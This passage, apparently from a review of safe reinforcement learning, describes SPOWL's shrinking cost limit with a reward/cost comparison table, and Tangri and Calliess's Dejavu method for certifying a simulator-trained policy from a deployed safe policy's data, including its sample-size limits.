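Fixed limits also worked poorly because the agent's cost estimates are high early in training. A strict limit therefore stopped it from exploring, and a looser one led to many more violations. SPOWL instead lowers its limit as the policy improves. The table compares SPOWL with TD-MPC2, a similar agent that ignores safety, and SafeDreamer, an earlier safe agent with a world model. Each entry gives reward and cost per episode after 5 million training steps.

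| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |

SPOWL gives up little reward on the first two tasks and much more on the last. It has no safety guarantee, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that it can break the limits early in training. They also found that the agent learns costs slowly because unsafe transitions are rare in its data.

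Tangri and Calliess offer a guarantee that does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. They assume that a safe policy already runs on the real system and that a simulator has produced a candidate to replace it. Their method, Dejavu, estimates the candidate's cost on the real system from the old policy's runs, giving more weight to actions the candidate would take more often. If the old policy brakes late 10 percent of the time and the candidate would do so half the time, each late-braking decision in those runs gets five times the weight. The candidate replaces the old policy only when an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit.

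A better simulator yields candidates with more slack, which need less real data to pass. When random variation in the data dominates, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Tangri and Calliess tested the method, Dejavu, on three simulated tasks, using a second, deliberately optimistic simulator for training. Across 20 training runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its allowed 10 percent chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy. It also earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR.

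The guarantee limits the average cost, and it assumes that the old policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. If the old policy never brakes late, its runs contain no information about late braking. Ruling out rare accidents also still takes many runs. Even without reweighting, it takes about 30,000 runs without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that crashes happen less than once in 10,000 runs.
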